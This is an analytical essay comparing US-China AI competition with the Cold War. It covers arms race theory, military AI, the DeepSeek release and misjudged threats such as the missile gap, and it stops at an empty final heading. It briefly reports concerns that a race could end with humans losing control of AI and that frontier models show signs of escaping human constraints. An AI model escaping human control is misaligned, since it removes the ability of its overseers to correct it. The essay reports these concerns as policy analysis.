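# AI competition with China compared with the Cold War rivalry with the Soviet Union

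## What is being compared, and how did the comparison arise?

The United States and China have the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and since about 2018 American officials, company executives and scholars have often described their competition as a new Cold War. The original Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, which lasted from about 1947 to 1991 without direct war between them. Many of the same people speak of an "AI arms race". In an arms race, two or more states build up weapons in response to each other, and the best-known example is the nuclear build-up of the Cold War.

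### The Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union fought Nazi Germany as allies, then fell out over the future of Europe. By 1955 each led a military alliance, NATO in the west and the Warsaw Pact in the east. American policy was based on containment, which meant using alliances, economic aid and sometimes troops to stop Soviet power and communist government from spreading. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper on AI that uses the period as a precedent, treats ideology as central to the rivalry, with each government seeking worldwide supremacy for its own political and economic model. Historians also stress each side's fear of the other's power. The two states avoided open war with each other but backed opposing sides in wars such as Vietnam and Afghanistan, which grew larger as a result.

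Only the United States had nuclear weapons until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Both countries then built thousands of warheads, and the bombers, missiles and submarines to carry them. On the usual account, deterrence kept these weapons out of use. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, and a government that expected to lose its own cities in retaliation had no reason to strike first. In *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Drexel describes the outcome as a decades-long stalemate during which the struggle for nuclear dominance continued.

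The superpowers also competed for prestige. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, into orbit, and in 1969 American astronauts walked on the Moon. Drexel argues that neither feat brought direct military or economic benefits, but that each advertised the political system behind it. This somewhat understates Sputnik's military significance, because a modified ballistic missile carried it into orbit and American planners understood that such a rocket could also carry a warhead.

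In the 1960s the two governments began to limit the danger of nuclear war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had brought them close to one, and the next year they set up a direct communications line and agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test. Agreements in 1972 capped missile launchers and missile defences, and a 1987 treaty eliminated a class of missiles. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* recounts that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has cited nuclear arms control as a precedent for keeping AI under control.

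### The competition over AI

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the dominant method in AI has for at least a decade turned ever-larger amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance. Compute, the processing power for training and running models, comes mostly from specialised chips. Governments can control these more easily than published algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical goods and very few firms can make the most advanced ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls, which are legal limits on selling specified goods or technology to specified countries,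 to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

Private companies build the frontier models in both countries: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI in China. Investors supply much of the money. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, and Zhipu raised about $2 billion from funding rounds and a stock market listing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, discloses that its main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. In the Cold War, by contrast, governments commissioned and owned the bombs and rockets. AI companies often sell much the same product to the public, other businesses and armed forces.

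AI is therefore a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across the whole economy. Electricity is the standard example, since a single power station can supply a school, a steelworks and a military radar. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) argued that if AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon, competition over it will be broad, the line between civilian and military uses will blur, and there will be many AI arms races instead of one between Washington and Beijing. Transformer reports that China's top economic planning body used the same analogy in the state newspaper *People's Daily*, placing AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

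The security dilemma still links AI to arms races. In a security dilemma, steps a state takes for its own defence look threatening to a rival, which then responds in kind. Suppose a country fears invasion and moves troops to its border. Its neighbour can't tell that the troops are there for defence, so it sends troops of its own. Both countries are now less safe, though neither wanted a war. AI can lead to the same spiral because a model that finds weak points in a country's own computer networks can also find them in another country's.

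Rendall and colleagues expect more intense competition over two technologies that companies hope to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which might follow soon after, would be far more capable than any human at nearly all of them. If a government thinks the first country to develop these technologies could dominate the rest, it has a reason to hurry, even if its rival has no plan to dominate anyone.

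### How the comparison arose

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan, as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), described AI as "a new focus of international competition". China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners wrote about national defence but also about an ageing population, medical care and "social stability", and they conceded that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips.

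Americans in the technology and defence industries took notice at once. According to Transformer, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted that China would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, a remark that opens the timeline in AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*. By the following spring *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey of technical research, reported "increasing rhetoric" about an AI arms race, citing the Chinese plan and the Russian president Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would lead the world.

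The words "cold war" came into use at about the same time. On 2 January 2018 *Risk 3* (Bremmer and Kupchan, 2018), written for Eurasia Group, a consultancy that sells political forecasts to businesses, named a "global tech cold war" among the year's main dangers. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence is the weapon of the next Cold War* gave the Soviet role to Russia, so China was not the only candidate. In October 2018 Bremmer and the journalist Nicholas Thompson published "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All" in *Wired*. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents, traces the phrase "AI cold war" to that article. Bremmer and Thompson meant it as a warning. They favoured cooperation with China on privacy and ethical standards, and feared that other countries would have to choose sides, as they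 had in the Cold War.

The terms "AI cold war" and "AI arms race" overlap heavily in the literature that He and Heeks reviewed. Unlike milder phrases such as "AI competition", both present a commercial and scientific contest as a national security threat, which can justify exceptional measures. Such language became routine in Washington during Trump's first term. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* noted "near-daily invocations of the Cold War" there.

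Technology companies used the rivalry to argue against regulation at home. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, also of Facebook, answered calls to break up large technology firms by pointing to the size of Chinese ones. According to the AI Now Institute's timeline, twelve former security officials made a similar case against antitrust law in September 2021, and their ties to the industry became public within about a week. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the arms race frame as a political tool that has weakened domestic and international rules since 2022, mainly in the United States but also in China.

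Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, while his company was winning Pentagon contracts. OpenAI had made a similar argument as early as 2017, when Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. According to the *New Yorker*, as cited by Transformer, one official later concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

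These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they do not show that the claims are false. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. The critics also have aims. The AI Now Institute, for example, campaigns for tighter control of large technology companies.

In November 2024 the historical analogy became a formal recommendation to lawmakers. Congress had created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, predates the Cold War and was a government undertaking. The commission instead wanted multiyear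 contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a defence rating that would put AI equipment ahead of other orders. It defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence.

All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Transformer describes one of them, Jacob Helberg, as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts. Another, Michael Kuiken, explained the proposal in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He argued that the United States had to be "the first mover" and cited the space race and the Apollo programme.

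### Sputnik and DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as some leading American models and seemed to have needed far less compute. On 27 January Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips for training AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The Democratic leader in the Senate repeated the label in a floor speech the same day as Nvidia's fall and warned that the country would "fall behind" unless Congress acted (Schumer 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

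People with different aims could use the parallel because everyone knew how the earlier rivalry had ended. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, Schumer argued for legislation by recalling the space race with the words "and America won". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Rampell (2025), a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, was almost cheerful in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, crediting the original Sputnik shock with decades of American dominance in science and engineering.

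The label describes the event poorly. Sputnik was a first for any country, whereas R1 matched models that American companies already had. The Soviet state launched Sputnik, while a private firm released R1 for anyone to download. DeepSeek had also trained R1 on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had built to a reduced specification so that it could still sell them in China. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, thought readers could learn more from the analogy about "American neuroses" than about DeepSeek. Looking back after a year, Siegler judged in *DeepSought* that the moment had "sputtered", but granted that it had been something of a wake-up call.

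Both governments interpreted DeepSeek's R1 model as confirming what they already believed. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares official statements in both countries with posts on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site. American officials took DeepSeek's chips as evidence that export controls leaked and needed tightening, while writers for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took them as evidence that the "technology blockade" had failed. In Liu and Widder's view, officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite those measures as proof of the race. Engineers on Zhihu were more measured, and pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

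### Official policy, and Beijing's answer

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its *AI Action Plan*, which opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The text in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) continues with the Cold War precedent, "Just like we won the space race", and calls for less regulation, faster construction of data centres and the export of American AI to allies. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS thought the talk of dominance might put off allies who already worry about depending on American technology. AI specialists were meeting in Shanghai when the plan appeared. A researcher told Transformer that one Chinese participant there complained that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

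Chinese officials reject the Cold War comparison. They have accused "some political forces in the US" of pushing the two countries to the brink of a new Cold War, and they use the phrase "cold war mentality" for American policies that restrict Chinese firms' access to technology and investment. He and Heeks document these statements and add that the repeated denunciations probably help keep the term popular. Chinese officials and experts do acknowledge competition, however. The State Council wrote of international competition in 2017, and Chinese military experts have called AI-enabled capabilities "a focal point in major power competition".

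### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the AI competition a new Cold War is making several claims at once, and some could be true while others are false. One is that AI resembles nuclear weapons or rockets closely enough for the lessons of those contests to apply. Another is that China is roughly as strong relative to the United States, as hostile to it and as separate from it as the Soviet Union was. The comparison also implies that political systems are in a struggle in which AI will strengthen either democracy or autocracy, and that whoever finishes first will win a lasting prize.

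*The Algorithms of August* accepted that AI arms races were coming but denied that the technology was like a nuclear weapon. Drexel accepts most of the Cold War comparison and concludes that the United States must extend its lead as far as it can. Rendall and colleagues take the winner's possible gains just as seriously but advise the opposite, because they think a race could end with humans losing control of the winner's AI.

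American policy has changed as officials have redefined winning. According to Transformer, officials under Biden increasingly feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to impose its will on every rival, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. Under Trump, Sacks defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a reason to sell chips widely, including to Chinese buyers. Nvidia wants to sell chips to Chinese model builders and calls the controls "misguided", while Anthropic, which competes with those companies, has lobbied for tighter controls.

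## Is there an AI arms race between the United States and China?

The American and Chinese militaries are adopting AI, companies in both countries compete for customers, and some of those companies want to build superintelligence. Officials and journalists call each of these contests an arms race. Scholars developed definitions of an arms race for battleships and missiles, and these help show that the label fits some of the AI contests better than others.

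### What counts as an arms race

*Arms Races* (Huntington, 1958) defines an arms race as a "progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions that have conflicting aims or fear each other, and much later work starts from this definition. Each side's increase, in numbers or in quality, must respond to the other's. Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, excluded the growth of the US Navy in the 1880s and 1890s because it was apparently unrelated to any other power's actions. He also excluded weapons that governments buy to help an industry or reduce unemployment.

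Huntington listed thirteen arms races since 1840, from the naval contest between Britain and France to the nuclear one between the superpowers. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editor calculated that the five races that ended in war had lasted about five years on average, and those that petered out about twenty. Huntington thought races in quality were safer than races in numbers. A race in numbers takes a growing share of national income until one side wants to settle the matter, whereas a new type of weapon makes old stocks obsolete and lets both sides start again. Competition over AI is mostly about quality, so if it is an arms race, it is the kind Huntington considered safer.

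In 1971 the strategist Colin Gray set stricter conditions for an arms race. The parties must know that they are antagonists, design their forces with the opponent in mind, compete in quantity or quality, and improve their forces rapidly. He later doubted the concept itself, and in *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) suggested that it might be "mainly metaphor" and that arms races might not differ from ordinary peacetime preparation for war. Soviet factories worked to five-year plans, and Gray thought Soviet planners responded much more to the overall level of American effort than to any particular American weapon. He wrote that the United States had "chosen only to jog while the Soviet Union has been running". Gray wanted a stronger American nuclear force, and his argument suited that aim, since opponents of new weapons often warned that each one would provoke a Soviet response.

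Most armed forces modernise all the time, so it is hard to say when modernisation becomes an arms race. According to the excerpts in Perlego's *The Arms Race*, the theorist Barry Buzan placed routine maintenance of the military balance at one end of a scale and reserved "arms racing" for the extreme at the other. He warned that rapid innovation blurs the boundary because states have to buy new equipment just to maintain their position. AI changes quickly enough to make this a serious problem.

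### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who drove ambulances in the First World War, expressed the interaction between rivals as a pair of equations. Let x be the size of one country's arsenal and y the size of its rival's. The first country adds to its arsenal at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here *k* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's weapons, and *a* measures how much the cost of its own weapons holds it back. The last term, *g*, is grievance, which leads the country to arm even if its rival has no weapons. The rival follows an equation of the same form.

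If the two countries are identical, y equals x and the equation becomes dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. With a = 0.5, g = 10 and k = 0.3, each country adds 10 − 0.2x a year, so the additions shrink as the arsenal grows and stop when it reaches 50. If k is 0.6 instead, each country adds 10 + 0.1x a year, so the additions grow as the arsenal grows and neither side stops.

| Years after starting from zero | Each arsenal if k = 0.3 | Each arsenal if k = 0.6 |
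|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 172 |
| 20 | 49 | 639 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,909 |

The race is unstable if the reaction term, k, exceeds the cost term, a. If the countries differ, their arsenals settle only when the product of the two reaction terms is smaller than the product of the two cost terms. Greater hostility, g, only raises the level at which the arsenals settle. With k at 0.3, doubling g to 20 moves that level from 50 to 100. Two hostile countries can therefore be heavily armed without being in an unstable race.

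Richardson fitted his equations to the defence budgets of the European alliances before 1914, and thought it almost self-evident that unstable arms races end in war. The Cold War arms race did not end that way. In an essay excerpted on Perlego, the economist J.-C. Lambelet sets out one explanation: the country with the smaller economy suffers more from each increase in arms spending and eventually gives up. Richardson himself said his equations showed "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

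The model is hard to apply to AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each government reacts to its own guess about the other's strength, which may be badly wrong.

### Military AI

The United States and China clearly meet some of the conditions for an arms race. Each treats the other as its main military rival and studies what the other is doing. Elsa Kania, who analysed Chinese military writings for CNAS in 2017, found that American programmes had shaped early Chinese thinking about AI in war. The Chinese government stated in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects "intelligentized" warfare, as it is usually translated, in which AI helps to find targets, advise commanders and steer large numbers of uncrewed vehicles.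 In Chinese doctrine, this is the stage after "informatized" warfare, which relies on digital networks and precision weapons. At the Communist Party congress in 2022, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

Chinese officers have been less confident that the PLA can do what its doctrine calls for. He and Heeks cite a study of Chinese-language articles by military experts, most of whom saw large barriers to using AI in the PLA and expected the United States to keep its lead. Officers who want larger budgets have a reason to stress their own military's weaknesses, as do their American counterparts.

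The best-known argument against calling the competition an arms race is based on military spending. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021), a former Pentagon official who works at CNAS, applied a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Military spending normally grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation. Wallace reserved "arms race" for cases in which pressure from each other drove two states to increase spending by more than 10 per cent a year, and sometimes by 20 or 25 per cent. Scharre accepted that the United States and China were arguably close enough in strength and preoccupied enough with each other to qualify. But Bloomberg Government had found only about $5 billion for AI research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total.

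Later figures weaken his case somewhat but do not overturn it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 American military spending rose by 5.7 per cent, to $997 billion, and China's by 7 per cent, to $314 billion. Both rates are above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Spending on AI has probably grown much faster than total military spending. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, although this is not the same category of spending that Bloomberg measured. Beijing publishes no comparable figure, but researchers at Georgetown University used procurement contracts to estimate in 2021 that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI.

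In January 2026 Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50 per cent more than the year before. That increase would put the United States far above Wallace's threshold, but his definition requires both states to increase military spending sharply, each in response to the other. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget and called the contest an "adoption competition" that favours the organisation that learns to use the technology.

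Scharre also argues that AI is not a weapon. He quotes Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, who wrote that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". This is a good objection to calling the whole field an arms race, since most AI has no military purpose, but it is weaker when the phrase is applied to drones that select their own targets, because those are weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to reject "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, while accepting that it could include an arms race in military applications.

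Some researchers think the race has begun. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe arms race dynamics as "already observable". They point to armies testing AI in current wars, and to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea sharing what they learn. Their evidence comes mainly from conflicts in which the United States and China are not fighting each other, so it is stronger evidence that military AI is spreading than that these two countries are reacting to each other. American leaders also speak of a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "military AI is going to be a race" and that "speed wins".

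Scharre prefers to call the military contest a "security dilemma", but he still considers it dangerous. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States should do if its rivals handed decisions to machines that acted faster than people, "even if they're bad". An army that keeps humans in charge might lose to one that does not, so both could automate more than either wants. Something similar has happened in financial markets, where automated traders reacting to one another in milliseconds contributed to sudden "flash crashes". Regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator has authority over two rival armies. Scharre accepts that the military contest could become an "arms race in speed", in the biological sense of predators and prey evolving against each other. Such a race could occur with budgets well below Wallace's threshold, which suggests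 that spending is a poor test for a technology whose military effect may have little to do with its cost.

Under Huntington's definition, one can reasonably argue that the two countries have begun an arms race in military AI, but the published figures don't support that claim under Wallace's.

### The commercial contest

Companies spend far more on AI than armies do, but little of that money buys weapons. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls creating AI tools "largely a business competition" and proposes revenue and market share as the best measures of success. Observers of earlier races could count battleships or missiles, but he argues that AI has so many statistics that people can select some to support almost any story about who is ahead. Lewis doesn't deny that the governments are rivals, and he thinks China wants to overtake the United States.

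Richardson's model helps explain why rising investment is weak evidence of a race. Each missile adds to the pressure to stop because it costs money and earns nothing, whereas a data centre can earn revenue that pays for the next one. Spending could therefore climb steeply even if Chinese and American companies ignored each other. Companies also compete with rivals in their own country, so OpenAI has to worry about Google as much as about DeepSeek.

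AI competition may be closer to an older form of competition that Huntington described. In the seventeenth century, he wrote, governments measured power by gold and silver, and accumulated wealth that they could later turn into armies. He considered this in some respects equivalent to an arms race, at a time when standing forces mattered less. Governments that support AI companies to strengthen their countries are doing much the same. Scharre gives a historical reason to take this kind of competition seriously. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia, and the economic gap led to a military one.

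Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish, and that the leader's progress helps its pursuers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors nevertheless learned from the release that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Chinese companies have also used distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in publicising such figures.

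Arbel and Tokson concede that a few producers have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because the knowledge is hard to write down and the factories are very expensive. Frontier AI needs those chips, so the American lead in compute may last longer than any lead in methods. A government that wants to keep that lead has reasons to compete hard even if there is no end point to reach.

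### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A race to superintelligence would have higher stakes, since the winner might gain a decisive strategic advantage or lose control of its own AI. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that even a selfish country would not clearly benefit from going fast.

Many people in the United States assume that the two countries are in an AI race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI governance, disputes that China is racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China being determined to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's reporting on how technology companies promoted the race is not fully independent support for this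 view, because its editor, Shakeel Hashim, is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a related study.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar but more cautiously worded judgement in October 2026. They write that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. American policy is also inconsistent. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if the United States were in a race for survival.

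Chinese government plans mostly support this reading. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Xi has described the Chinese approach as strongly oriented towards applications. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) contrasts this practical programme with American "dreams of superintelligence". Jacobin is a socialist magazine that favours tighter control of technology companies, and its contrast oversimplifies the difference between the two countries.

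Some Chinese companies have the same ambitions as their American rivals. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That September its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Official documents are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Chinese authorities advised leading AI researchers in early 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might disclose confidential information.

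Investment suggests that China is not making an all-out effort. Stanford University's *AI Index* put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures omit much Chinese state funding, which is hard to trace, but the missing amount would have to be about $100 billion to close the gap. Low investment is also better evidence of how much Chinese companies can spend than of how much they want to, because a shortage of advanced chips could be limiting their spending.

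In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?". It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, as quoted on the forum LessWrong that month, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. The essay is strong evidence that the Chinese leadership does not dismiss superintelligence as an American fantasy. It is consistent with a government wanting limits on the technology, but officials who believe in an intelligence explosion also have a new reason to fear that the United States will achieve one first.

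Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence while the state concentrates on putting AI to use. That could change quickly, and a secret programme would leave few public traces. Rendall and colleagues think that American talk of a race might persuade Beijing to join one.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials twice misjudged Soviet strength badly enough to affect policy. In July 1955, foreign observers at an air show near Moscow watched ten of the new long-range bombers that NATO called "Bison" fly past. The planes circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so the observers counted 28. American analysts, who had little other evidence, extrapolated from such sightings and from guesses about factory capacity. They projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by about 1960, but it never had as many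 as 200 in this period. American U-2 spy planes began flying over the country in July 1956, and their photographs of nearly empty airfields helped end the scare. By then Congress had voted extra money for the B-52, and the United States eventually built 744 of them.

Fear of a missile gap followed Sputnik. In a national intelligence estimate of August 1958, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The columnist Joseph Alsop printed higher numbers, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that it existed, but the photographs that supported him were secret and covered only part of Soviet territory. American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Later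 accounts put the number of operational Soviet missiles at about four, when the United States had several times as many.

Kennedy's administration went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, but he now faced a real missile gap in America's favour, which was one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

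In Richardson's model, such mistakes can turn a stable rivalry into a race. In the example with k = 0.3, both arsenals settle at 50. If each country overestimates the other's arsenal by 50%, k effectively rises to 0.45 and the arsenals settle at 200. If each believes the other has twice as many weapons as it does, k effectively rises to 0.6 and the build-up never stops, even though neither country has become more hostile.

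### Who gains from an exaggerated threat

The US Air Force produced the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers and would also have received most of the new American missiles. The Army and the Navy, which competed with it for money, estimated far fewer. The high estimates also benefited aircraft manufacturers, opposition politicians and, for a time, Khrushchev, who wanted to look stronger than he was. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the technology industry's lobbying over AI, where people with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition are well placed to exaggerate a foreign threat. Few outsiders can check what a company says about its own unreleased models or those of its rival.

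According to Jacobin, Silicon Valley feared losing the Chinese market when the first Trump administration blacklisted Chinese companies, and some chip firms later lobbied against Biden's export controls. Attitudes changed as AI companies came to need power stations, data centres and lighter regulation. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg argued that obstacles to building power stations and data centres endangered the American lead over China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the race would "determine the future of the free world", and later raised money from technology investors for a hedge fund that held AI shares. According to He and Heeks, Eric Schmidt has been accused of seeking public money by invoking the Chinese threat while pursuing investments in China's AI industry.

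Governments also promote the idea of a race. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the US Department of Energy as declaring that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". He and Heeks cite the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter in order to mobilise local officials, companies and the public. This slightly complicates Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding, because although American actors may have created the narrative of a race to superintelligence, the Chinese government has its own reasons to talk about technological rivalry.

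Even when a rival is as strong as officials say, a build-up may be the wrong response. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Haydn Belfield and a co-author use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that is "poorly matched to its security environment". But Glaser thinks a state that faces a real and growing danger may be right to build weapons even when it knows that its rival will respond.

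### The opposite mistake

American governments have also underestimated their rivals. On 20 September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union could not have an atomic bomb before the middle of 1950 and would most probably have one by the middle of 1953. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August, and Truman announced the test three days after the CIA's estimate. The Pentagon also underestimated Soviet missile numbers after the missile gap turned out not to exist. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist whom Gray cites, compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with later counts and found that most had been too low. Analysts seem to have overcorrected for their earlier overestimates.

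People who want the United States to compete harder can reasonably point out that underestimating a rival leaves a country unprepared. Investors underestimated DeepSeek, as the fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025 showed. Underestimates can also intensify a rivalry. The shock of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 helped persuade Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, which sped up the nuclear build-up much as overestimates of the Soviet bomber fleet did.

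Chinese AI is in one respect easier to assess than Soviet bombers were in 1955, when American analysts relied on displays such as the Moscow air show. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, so outsiders can test them within days. Outsiders cannot test models that companies keep private or systems inside People's Liberation Army command posts. For those, they still have to rely on budgets, speeches and parades.

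## How does competing over AI differ from competing over nuclear weapons?

People usually compare AI to nuclear weapons because both technologies emerged during rivalry between great powers and both could kill enormous numbers of people. But Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences outweigh the similarities. Some of the differences they and others propose are weaker than they look, because the nuclear competition was less orderly than people now remember.

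### Peaceful and military uses

AI has civilian uses that nuclear weapons lack, so a government has reasons to compete over it even if it fears no other country. Giving up AI would mean losing medical research, cheaper software and whatever else the technology adds to the country's economy, as well as a weapon. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. Power stations run on uranium enriched far below bomb grade, and countries can promise not to enrich it further or extract plutonium from spent fuel. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable line, since the same model that helps chemists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

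*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with several earlier targets of arms control, notes that civilian and military nuclear programmes share facilities and technology. Centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs by enriching the uranium further. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But inspectors can weigh and track uranium, and nothing in an AI model plays the same role.

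Because AI has so many uses, it may also take longer to affect the balance of power. Everyone could see what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima within days. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst, points out in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb such technologies often mattered more than inventing them. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* also predicts that AGI will follow the path of earlier information technologies. If they are right, a country whose AI research is a year behind may lose little.

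### Companies and governments

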